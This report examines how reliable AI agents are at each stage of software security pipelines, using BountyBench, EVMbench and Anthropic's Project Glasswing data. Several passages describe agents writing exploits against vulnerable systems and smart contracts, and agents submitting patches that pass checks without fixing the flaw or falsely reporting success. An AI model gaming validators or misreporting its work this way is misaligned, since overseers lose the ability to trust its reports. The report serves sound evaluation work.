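# Uneven Reliability Across the Stages of AI Agent Pipelines, and How Overseers Allocate Trust

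## Why one success rate cannot describe a pipeline

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Companies now give agents whole jobs, most of which have several parts. A pipeline is a job done in successive stages, each using the output of the one before. Each stage is a subtask with its own input, output and test of success. The overseer is the person or organisation that decides which outputs to accept, check or reject. An agent can be reliable at one stage and poor at the next, so an overseer who knows only its overall success rate has little basis for deciding what to do with a particular output.

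### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the work of the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

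The gap between kinds of work was wider. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching for problems in training runs, the long computations in which models learn from data. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. These two rates cover a longer period than the October figure of 46% and are not tied to a task length, so that figure is not their average.

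A pooled rate like this also changes with the mix of tasks. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts, the pooled rate would be 52%. If they then shifted to four monitoring tasks for every serving task, it would rise to 68% even though the agents had not improved.

The mix of work given to agents at OpenAI did change. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 6, 2026) sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates describe only those tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents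 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise since March. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

In the September report, an "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, sorted other agents' work into successes and failures. OpenAI analyzed only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome and left out those whose outcome stayed uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' numbers do not form one series. If the exclusions carried over, they probably push the estimate upward, since tasks with clear outcomes are often well defined, and agents tend to do better on those. The "unaided" condition is also a real restriction, because in the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour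 tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI describes AI research as a process in which people must design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. But the published success rates cover separate tasks, so they do not show where improvements are lost between idea and finished model. Software security is the best field for that kind of measurement, because its stages have fairly sharp boundaries and people have scored them one by one.

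### The security pipeline

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. For example, a photo viewer might set aside memory for a 100-character caption but never check that the caption fits. A 5,000-character caption would spill into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chose the extra characters carefully could sometimes make the viewer run the attacker's commands. People using the viewer on ordinary photos would notice nothing wrong.

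Detection means finding the vulnerability, for instance by reading the code and noticing that the length check is missing. Triage means deciding whether a reported vulnerability is real and how serious it is. The report would be a false alarm if another part of the viewer already cut long captions short, but the matter would be urgent if the viewer opened photos from strangers automatically. A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or program that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it, in this case a photo with an oversized caption that crashes the viewer. Many teams build the PoC before they finish triage because a crash largely settles whether the flaw is real.

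A patch is a change to code meant to fix a fault. Validation comes next, and a validator is any test, tool, model or person that accepts or rejects a stage's output. Validating a patch commonly involves rerunning the PoC to see whether the crash has gone, running the program's existing tests, and having someone who knows the code read the change. In the release stage, the maintainers, who are responsible for the program, add the patch to the official code, publish a new version and get it onto users' machines. Remediation covers everything from writing the patch to getting it into the software people run.

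A plausible patch passes the checks that were run, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the root cause and preserves the program's intended behaviour. For example, if a patch made the photo viewer reject captions of exactly 5,000 characters, the PoC would no longer crash it, but a caption of 5,001 characters would still crash it. Deleting the caption feature would remove the flaw, but users would lose their captions. That loss is a regression, a new defect that a change introduces in behaviour that used to work.

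### How stage rates combine

A vulnerability leaves users' machines only if every stage succeeds on it. Write S1 for success at the first stage, S2 for success at the second, and so on, and read the upright bar as "given that". Then

P(end-to-end success) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × …

and so on to the last stage. The product shrinks quickly. Six stages that each succeed 90% of the time, given success so far, deliver a finished fix in 53% of cases. To reach 90% over the whole pipeline, each of the six would need a rate of about 98.3%.

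The conditions after the bar are easy to drop, and dropping them can make an estimate of the end-to-end rate badly wrong. Suppose one team tests an agent's detection and finds that it catches 60% of vulnerabilities. Another team gives the same agent the location of every vulnerability and finds that it patches 50% of them correctly. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, which is the correct end-to-end rate only if success at patching is independent of success at detection. Suppose half the vulnerabilities are shallow and half are deep, and the agent detects 90% of the shallow ones and 30% of the deep ones, which makes 60% overall. If it also patches 80% of the shallow ones and 20% of the deep ones, the end-to-end rate is 39%, because it mostly finds flaws it can fix. If the patching rates are reversed, because the easily spotted flaws need a redesign, the end-to-end rate is 21%. The two teams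 would publish the same numbers in both cases. Separate rates of 60% and 50% are compatible with any end-to-end rate between 10% and 50%.

Difficulty is only one source of dependence between stages. Tests of patching alone usually give the agent an accurate description of the flaw, but in a working pipeline the agent gets the detection stage's output, including any mistakes. When one model handles several stages, a single misreading of the code can spoil both the patch and the test meant to catch a bad patch. Mathematics has a recent example of linked failures. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts on October 7, 2026, a day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

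Even a correctly computed end-to-end rate omits the information an overseer needs most. For example, suppose two hypothetical pipelines work on software with 1,000 vulnerabilities, and neither loses any vulnerabilities at the triage, PoC or release stages. Pipeline A detects 40% of the vulnerabilities and correctly patches 90% of those, while Pipeline B detects 90% and correctly patches 40% of those.

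| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never found | 600 | 100 |
| Found and patched wrongly | 40 | 540 |
| Found and patched correctly | 360 | 360 |

Both pipelines have an end-to-end rate of 36%. Flawless patching would raise Pipeline A from 360 correct fixes to only 400, which is hardly worth the effort. Flawless detection would raise it to 900 if the agent patched the newly found flaws as reliably as the old ones, though the shallow and deep example suggests that this assumption is generous. For Pipeline B, flawless detection would bring the total to 400 and flawless patching to 900. So the overseer of Pipeline A should plant known flaws in the code to see how many the agent misses, and run a different tool on the same code. The overseer of Pipeline B should test every patch with new inputs and have someone read it. Overseers need the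 stage rates to direct review effort where it prevents the most harm, and they cannot work those out from the 36% alone.

### Actual success, apparent success and reliance

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows which patches are correct. In practice, the overseer sees a validator's verdict. Actual success is how often a stage does what it should. Apparent success is how often it passes whatever check someone applied. Reliance is how much the overseer depends on the output, for instance by accepting it without checking it further. People often merge the three, but one can rise while another falls.

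Suppose both pipelines use a validator that only reruns the PoC, and that it accepts every correct patch and three quarters of the wrong ones. Pipeline A would then have 390 accepted patches and Pipeline B would have 765. B's apparent success rate would be 76.5%, about twice A's 39%, even though each has fixed the same 360 vulnerabilities. An accepted patch would be correct 92% of the time if it came from A, but only 47% of the time if it came from B.

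OpenAI's 46% measures apparent success, because it relies on a judgement of each task's outcome. The more accurate those judgements are, the closer the figure is to actual success. Tests with fixed answers also measure success imperfectly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of coding ability, are broken. Scores on those tasks reflect the tasks' flaws more than the agent's ability.

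Checks on a finished product can miss problems from earlier stages. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with US national laboratories, assessed 135 AI-generated research papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set. All 135 were complete submissions, so an overseer who counted finished manuscripts would have recorded every one as a success.

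Usage is only a rough guide to reliance, so reliance needs to be measured separately. In October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Yet in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". A researcher who thinks poorly of some of the agents' output and checks it line by line can still run them all day, as can a colleague who checks nothing, so hours of use cannot distinguish the two.

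A figure from Anthropic, another AI developer, also measures reliance more than success. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure comes from an index that weights tasks by the human working time they represent and rests partly on ratings that Claude generated. The 26% is the share of work that went to the agent, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of delegated tasks that came out right.

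### Why a false success costs more than a visible failure

When an agent reports that it could not write a patch, the overseer loses the time and computation spent on the attempt. The vulnerability stays on the list of open problems, and a person or another agent can try again. A stage that succeeds 60% of the time, and whose failures are always visible, reaches 94% after three tries if the tries are independent. Tries are seldom independent, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, but retrying still raises the success rate somewhat.

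A false report of success closes the item, so no one retries it. Later stages build on the bad output, and users install an update that they wrongly believe protects them. A security patch that misses the root cause also shows attackers where to look, because they compare old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The false report also enters the agent's record as a success, which gives the overseer a reason to check less next time.

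An agent with a higher success rate can still waste more of people's time when it fails. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, Agent X completes 70, openly fails at 28 and falsely reports success on 2, while Agent Y completes 85, openly fails at 5 and falsely reports success on 10. If an open failure takes up one hour of someone's time and a false report takes up twenty, Agent X's failures take up 68 hours and Agent Y's take up 205. Agent Y's failures would take up less time than Agent X's only if each false report took up less than about three hours. An agent's stated confidence could help an overseer pick out Agent Y's ten false reports if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of success.

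The comparison has limits. When attackers are already using a vulnerability, an honest "could not fix" still leaves users exposed, and a partial patch may be better than none. Detection is also a difficult case because its failures are silent. If an agent misses a vulnerability in the photo viewer's code and reports that there are none, it has falsely reported success, and no later stage will expose the mistake because nothing was passed on. The 600 vulnerabilities that Pipeline A never found do not appear in any queue or list of rejected patches.

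## BountyBench and EVMbench: finding, exploiting and fixing scored separately

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents on the same work. Many security benchmarks cover only one stage, but BountyBench and EVMbench separately score finding a flaw, exploiting it and fixing it. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published BountyBench in 2025, and OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. Exploiting a flaw means using it in an actual attack, so a working exploit is a strong form of PoC. The hardest stage differs between the two benchmarks, and much of the difference comes from how they define the tasks.

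### BountyBench's three tasks

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. All had earned "bug bounties", rewards that organisations pay to people who report or fix flaws. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability became three tasks, called Detect, Exploit and Patch. One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers with about 71,000 lines of code. It let users delete other organisations' projects because it never checked who owned them.

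On Detect, the agent receives the code, access to a running copy of the system and some test logins, but no hint about the flaw. It must submit an attack script. The grader runs the script on the vulnerable version and then on copies that each have one known flaw fixed. If the attack works on the original but fails on a fixed copy, the agent must have used that flaw. The grader also accepts attacks that cause certain kinds of visible damage, such as taking the server down.

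On Exploit, the agent also receives the original bug report and a script that checks for one specific attack. For Lunary, it gets the ID of another user's project and must delete that project. The attack must work on the vulnerable version and fail on the fixed one.

On Patch, the agent receives a description of the flaw and edits the code. The grader then runs the researchers' exploit, which must fail, and checks on the system's normal functions, which must still pass. One successful Lunary patch added a condition to a single line so that the system deleted a project only if it belonged to the user's organisation.

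The agents had up to three attempts at each task. Codex CLI and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The custom agents use a simpler program that the researchers built.

| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
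| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Each column has 40 tasks, so 12.5% is five flaws and 5% is two. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the rates would vary with a different draw of systems and flaws. On Detect, only Codex CLI with o3 scored clearly above zero, so the order of the other agents in that column means little. On Patch, both Codex CLI agents scored clearly higher than all five custom agents.

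The software around the model made a large difference. The same model, o3, patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% when run in the custom agent. Codex CLI has a dedicated editing tool that checks each change before applying it, while the custom agents edited files with raw commands and sometimes spent many steps trying to apply their own patches. The custom agents were also limited to 50 model calls, while Codex CLI had no such limit, so the editing tool may not account for the whole difference.

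Exploit scores are harder to interpret because a model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same zero as one that is unable to. Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% of the time with o4-mini, apparently for safety reasons.

### Newer models

All of these models are well out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten agents, but they too run on models from 2025. Other benchmarks give a better idea of what current models can do.

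Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated in November, uses crashes in open-source software. In 60 of its tasks, the agent gets a program and its source code, with no description of the bug, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. In another 56, it gets a crashing input and a crash report and has to write a patch. The leading model, Wonder, scored 80% overall. Even if it solved every patching task, it must have found and triggered about 60% of the undescribed bugs. The agent knows which program to crash, which narrows the search, so the 60% is not directly comparable with BountyBench's 12.5%.

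*CWE-bench* (2026) asks agents to find and repair a vulnerability without being told its type or location. The best agent succeeded on 79% of 250 tasks in at least one of four attempts. A model that found only an eighth of the flaws could not have come close to that rate, though an overseer would still have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

### Giving the agent more information

BountyBench's low detection rates could reflect trouble searching the code or trouble turning a discovery into an attack. To vary the difficulty, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents at four levels of information. The first level was the ordinary Detect task. The second added the flaw's category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. The third also included the title of the bug report, which for Lunary revealed that users could delete any organisation's project.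 The fourth gave the full report, which made the task Exploit.

Agents performed better when they had more information about the flaw. Two scored clearly above zero when given the category, and all eight did when given the title. Rewards for the distinct flaws they found totaled $5,825 on the ordinary Detect task and $8,830 with the category. But Codex CLI with o4-mini and the custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro both earned less with the category than without it, which is unsurprising when one valuable flaw can change an agent's total.

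A defender who knows nothing about the flaw could still supply its category by running the agent once for each entry in the catalogue, which has fewer than 1,000. Codex CLI with o3 cost about $2.44 per task at this level, including retries, so checking one codebase for every category would cost up to about $2,400 at 2025 prices. The defender would also have to sort through hundreds of reports, most of them about types of flaw that the code did not contain.

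The experiment did not perfectly isolate the effect of information. The title for a flaw in curl, a tool for transferring data, included the flaw's public identification number, which Claude Code used to look up an official description online. Giving the agent the full report also changes the test of success, because the agent then has to perform one prescribed attack and can see the script that will check it.

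### EVMbench

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and many of them hold money. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one can often take the money immediately and irreversibly. EVMbench launched with 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits. Most of the audits were public competitions in which independent auditors looked for flaws.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes with the same names as BountyBench's tasks but different rules. In Detect, the agent reads the code and writes a report but does not need to build an exploit, and a language model judges how many of the auditors' findings the report contains. In Patch, the agent has to edit the contracts so that they keep working and the attack fails. In Exploit, the agent attacks contracts on a private test blockchain, and a program measures how much money the agent took.

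Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top Detect score at launch, 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the top Patch and Exploit scores, 41.5% and 72.2%. Patching was the easiest task for most BountyBench agents, but it had the lowest top score on EVMbench. OpenAI's page now lists 117 vulnerabilities and a top Exploit score of 71.0%, with no explanation for the change.

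Agents exploited a larger share of flaws than they found, even though an attacker normally has to find a flaw before using it. This is possible because the scores cover different sets of flaws. Detect uses all 120, Patch uses 45 and Exploit uses only 24. Detect also requires agents to find every known flaw in a codebase, and OpenAI found that they sometimes stopped after reporting one. In Exploit, the goal is explicit and an agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds, whereas an auditor has no comparable signal that the search is complete.

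### Problems with EVMbench's data

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, criticised EVMbench because the best models had probably seen some of the relevant audit reports in training. Most of the benchmark's vulnerabilities came from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and the models' training data ran to mid or late 2025. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but models can still use what they have memorised.

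OpenZeppelin then reviewed some of the newer audits, where memorisation was less likely, and concluded that at least four vulnerabilities listed as severe could not be exploited. One supposedly let a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the record of who placed the order, and the contract rejects cancellations without that record.

An agent that correctly dismissed those four findings would score lower on Detect than one that repeated the auditors' mistake. Four findings out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested 26 combinations of model, software and settings on Detect, and the agents from sixth to thirteenth place were within 2.5 points of one another. Four invalid findings could reorder that group, but they could not erase Claude Opus 4.6's ten-point lead. OpenZeppelin reviewed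 only part of the dataset, so there may be more errors. It also sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

The effect of memorisation is harder to estimate. Peng and colleagues assembled 22 real attacks on smart contracts from after mid-February 2026, too late to appear in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade, or 65%, compared with 47.5% in their run of EVMbench. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 37.5% on EVMbench to 30% on the new attacks. If memorisation explained most of the EVMbench scores, both models should have done worse on the new attacks. But each new case contained only one flaw, and nearly every agent caught six of the flaws, so the new set may have been easier for some models.

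Neither set of Detect scores penalises false alarms. An agent could report 20 flaws, only three of them real, and receive full credit for the three. BountyBench is stricter, because an imaginary flaw will not produce a working attack.

### Why the weakest stage changes

Small changes to a task can reverse the ranking of the same model's scores across the stages. The table below gives four examples. The first two use Zhang and colleagues' records of BountyBench patches, and the other two use figures from Peng and colleagues, with Cantina's launch score as the upper limit for GPT-5.2.

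| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, custom agent | Patch no longer has to keep the software working | Exploit 55%, Patch 50% | Exploit 55%, Patch 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom agent | Patch no longer has to keep the software working | Exploit 67.5%, Patch 60% | Exploit 67.5%, Patch 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent learns which mechanism is broken | Exploit 62.5%, Patch at most 41.5% | Exploit 76.4%, Patch 90.2% |
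| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recent real attacks replace EVMbench's tasks | Detect 47.5%, Exploit 58.3% | Detect 65%, Exploit 0% |

The GPT-5.2 result is the best evidence that BountyBench's Patch scores are high because the agent starts with a known flaw. EVMbench's Patch mode normally requires the agent to find the flaw first. When GPT-5.2 was given a hint about which mechanism was broken, its score more than doubled, to close to the 90% Codex CLI reached on BountyBench. EVMbench also attributes most of the difficulty in Patch to finding the flaw. The original ranking of Exploit and Patch scores is less certain than the effect of the hint, because GPT-5.2 scored no more than 37.5% on Exploit in Peng and colleagues' own runs.

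BountyBench's Detect task is also a narrow measure of finding flaws. It gives credit only for the flaws on its list and for attacks that cause certain kinds of damage. An agent that found a previously unknown way to read private data from Lunary would score zero unless the attack also triggered one of the general damage checks, even though Lunary's developers would want the report. Patch avoids this problem because the task specifies in advance what the agent should fix. BountyBench's data cannot show how many real discoveries the grader missed, so its Detect scores may understate how often the agents found something useful.

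The requirement for a working exploit lowers the Detect scores too, but it cannot explain the whole gap between finding and fixing. Codex CLI with o3 succeeded on Detect for 12.5% of the flaws and failed on Exploit for 52.5%, even with the full report. Even if it had spotted every flaw it could not exploit, its detection rate would have been at most 65%, still well below its 90% on Patch. This assumes that an agent can exploit a flaw it finds itself whenever it can exploit the same flaw from a report.

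Without checks on normal functions, an agent could pass Patch by deleting the whole program. These checks matter most for the custom agents. GPT-4.1 wrote patches that stopped the exploit for 34 of the 40 flaws, but only 20 of those also passed the checks. Claude Code stopped the exploit in all 40 cases and passed everything in 35. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed a flaw in PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training AI models, but broke seven of the 50 core functions that the grader tested.

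Even the stricter test shows only that a patch is plausible. The number of checks ranged from one for GluonCV, a computer vision toolkit, to 10,572 for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, so a regression was far more likely to go unnoticed in some systems than in others. A newer agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher still on another benchmark, SEC-bench, passing 97.3% of the patching tasks, but *PatchBench* (2026) warns that a patch can pass SEC-bench's test by merely suppressing the crash.

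Exploit scores depend just as much on how success is defined. Anthropic ran its Claude models on ExploitBench, which measures how far an attack gets against 41 known flaws. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards a full attack. A benchmark that counted a triggered flaw as success would therefore hide most of the difference between the models.

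Peng and colleagues changed several conditions when they tested exploitation on the recent attacks. The agents worked on a copy of the live blockchain from just before each real attack, had six hours and had to make a net profit, whereas EVMbench gives partial credit for taking some of the money. Five agents tried all 22 cases, and none succeeded in any. Peng and colleagues took this as evidence against EVMbench's conclusion that discovery is the main obstacle. The result shows that finding a flaw was not enough in these cases, but the failures could be due to harder contracts, the stricter test or both.

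### The claim that AI finds flaws better than it fixes them

An agent can find many vulnerabilities and still have a low detection rate. The common claim that AI is strong at detection and weak at remediation, which seems to contradict BountyBench, usually rests on the number of flaws that agents find in live software, in large searches such as Project Glasswing. Suppose the software in use contains 100,000 vulnerabilities and an agent finds 5% of them, or 5,000. If the agent patches 90% of those correctly, 500 still lack a correct patch, and the maintainers have 5,000 patches to review and release. The agent would be far better at patching than at detection, but the maintainers would see thousands of discoveries and a long queue of repairs.

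BountyBench's Patch task also covers only the first part of remediation. It ends when the grader accepts the code, so a 90% success rate doesn't measure the maintainers' review or the release. Delays in either step could hold up all 5,000 fixes, even if the agent had written them all correctly.

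## Project Glasswing: discovery that outran verification, repair and release

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers find them with similar models. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more organisations. The partners scan their own code, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

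Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that progress on software security is now limited by how quickly people can "verify, disclose, and patch" the flaws AI finds, and no longer by the speed of finding them. The open-source scans are the better test of that claim because Anthropic publishes a count for each step.

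### From candidate to patch

A Claude model first produces candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the candidates, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The table compares Anthropic's May 22 dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with its November 2 dashboard.

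| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models produced candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Firms reviewed | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Firms confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Maintainers received after review | 467 (27.1% of those confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
| Maintainers received without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers received in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
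| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 (90.9% of those received) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Maintainers patched | 97 (6.1% of those received) | 629 (12.4%) |

Between the two dates, the share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, or one patch for every six or seven new reports. The backlog probably grew somewhat more than these figures show, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

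In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had first explained in May that most reports were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows before details become public. Those 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches in the November count had fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those early reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share could be lower if many of the early reports were duplicates, or if maintainers fixed flaws without telling anyone, which Anthropic also suspected.

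The largest backlog is of candidate bugs that have not yet been reported to maintainers. In November, about 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human triage is the bottleneck in disclosure. It also has confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report yet, although maintainers already knew about some of the 6,009 confirmed findings.

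### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The 94.2% confirmation rate suggests that false reports are rare, but Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. The firms also prioritized the findings that looked most severe, so the rate may not hold for the candidates still in the queue.

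The curl project offers an independent check because its maintainers publish their verdicts. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding described a vulnerability that did not exist but that its suggested change would have introduced.

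Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the rate the security firms reported. But only 11% were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap exists because the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. That probably does not explain all of it, since Stenberg says about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these findings.

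Claude's severity ratings show a similar bias. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. His comparison covers only the small share of findings that had both ratings.

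Garrity also doubted the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when someone edits its details. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is more telling. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first.

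Maintainers' complaints about AI reports have changed. Many used to receive reports of flaws that a model had invented. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that such reports have practically disappeared from curl since the spring and that the harder problem is now the high volume of good ones. AI tools often supply a working proof of concept, which used to take a human reporter considerable effort. Like many human reporters, they are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity. Within triage, AI is therefore better at showing that a fault exists than at deciding how much it matters.

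The second task now takes up much of the maintainers' time, because they have to read reports that may run to hundreds of lines and work out whether any real application could trigger the fault. In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest and return to other work (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). In October, the project moved reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hoped that outsiders would share the work and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to use the flaws.

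### What the scans missed

Neither confirmation rates nor the number of discoveries can show how many flaws a model missed, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the scanned code contains. For example, Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the newer setup found flaws the older one had missed, but it does not show how many Mythos missed.

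Mythos found very little in curl at first. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that someone with access to the model scanned the project's 178,000 lines of code in May and sent him the results. The maintainers accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he considered AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

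The difference from Firefox does not necessarily mean that Mythos worked worse on curl. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes to curl in the preceding months, which removed many of the easier flaws. Firefox is also a far larger program, and Mozilla's own engineers could run the model repeatedly, whereas curl's maintainers received the results of one scan.

However, later discoveries show that many vulnerabilities remained in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the June release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. The September release fixed nine and the October release 22. The May scan had found only one of those 49. Some of the others may have entered the code after May, but if even half were already there, the scan caught only one flaw in 25.

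In late August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had also returned an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and submitted 29 reports. Within days the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low-severity, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE sells a competing product and chose to publicise a comparison it won. But Stenberg had posted the empty results before AISLE submitted its reports, and the maintainers decided which reports described real vulnerabilities.

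Mythos also missed a more serious flaw, a high-severity bug in how curl handles uploads. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner on September 15. Curl kept a pointer to memory it had already released (Stenberg, *A UAF turned RCE*, 2026). A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, under conditions that would be very hard to meet in practice, run code on the user's machine. The flaw affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 (Programmez!, *curl 8.23.0*, 2026), so it was already in the code that Mythos scanned in May. The scan results listed the relevant protocol, HTTP/2, among the areas covered and recorded no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

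OSS Scanner itself uses Mythos and other Claude models (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). So if a model misses a flaw in one scan, the same family of models might still find it with different instructions, more computation or a newer version. A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is safe, and it gives an overseer reason to try another tool or scan again later.

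### Scarce reviewers or poor patches

Repair could be slow because AI writes poor patches, because too few people are available to check them, or for both reasons. Readers cannot tell which from the dashboard, because it does not show how many reports came with a proposed patch or how many of those patches the maintainers used.

The order in which maintainers patch flaws suggests that they are short-staffed. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Overloaded maintainers would likely fix the worst flaws first. Several told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's estimate that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average is less informative than it looks, because the early data contained mostly the quickest repairs.

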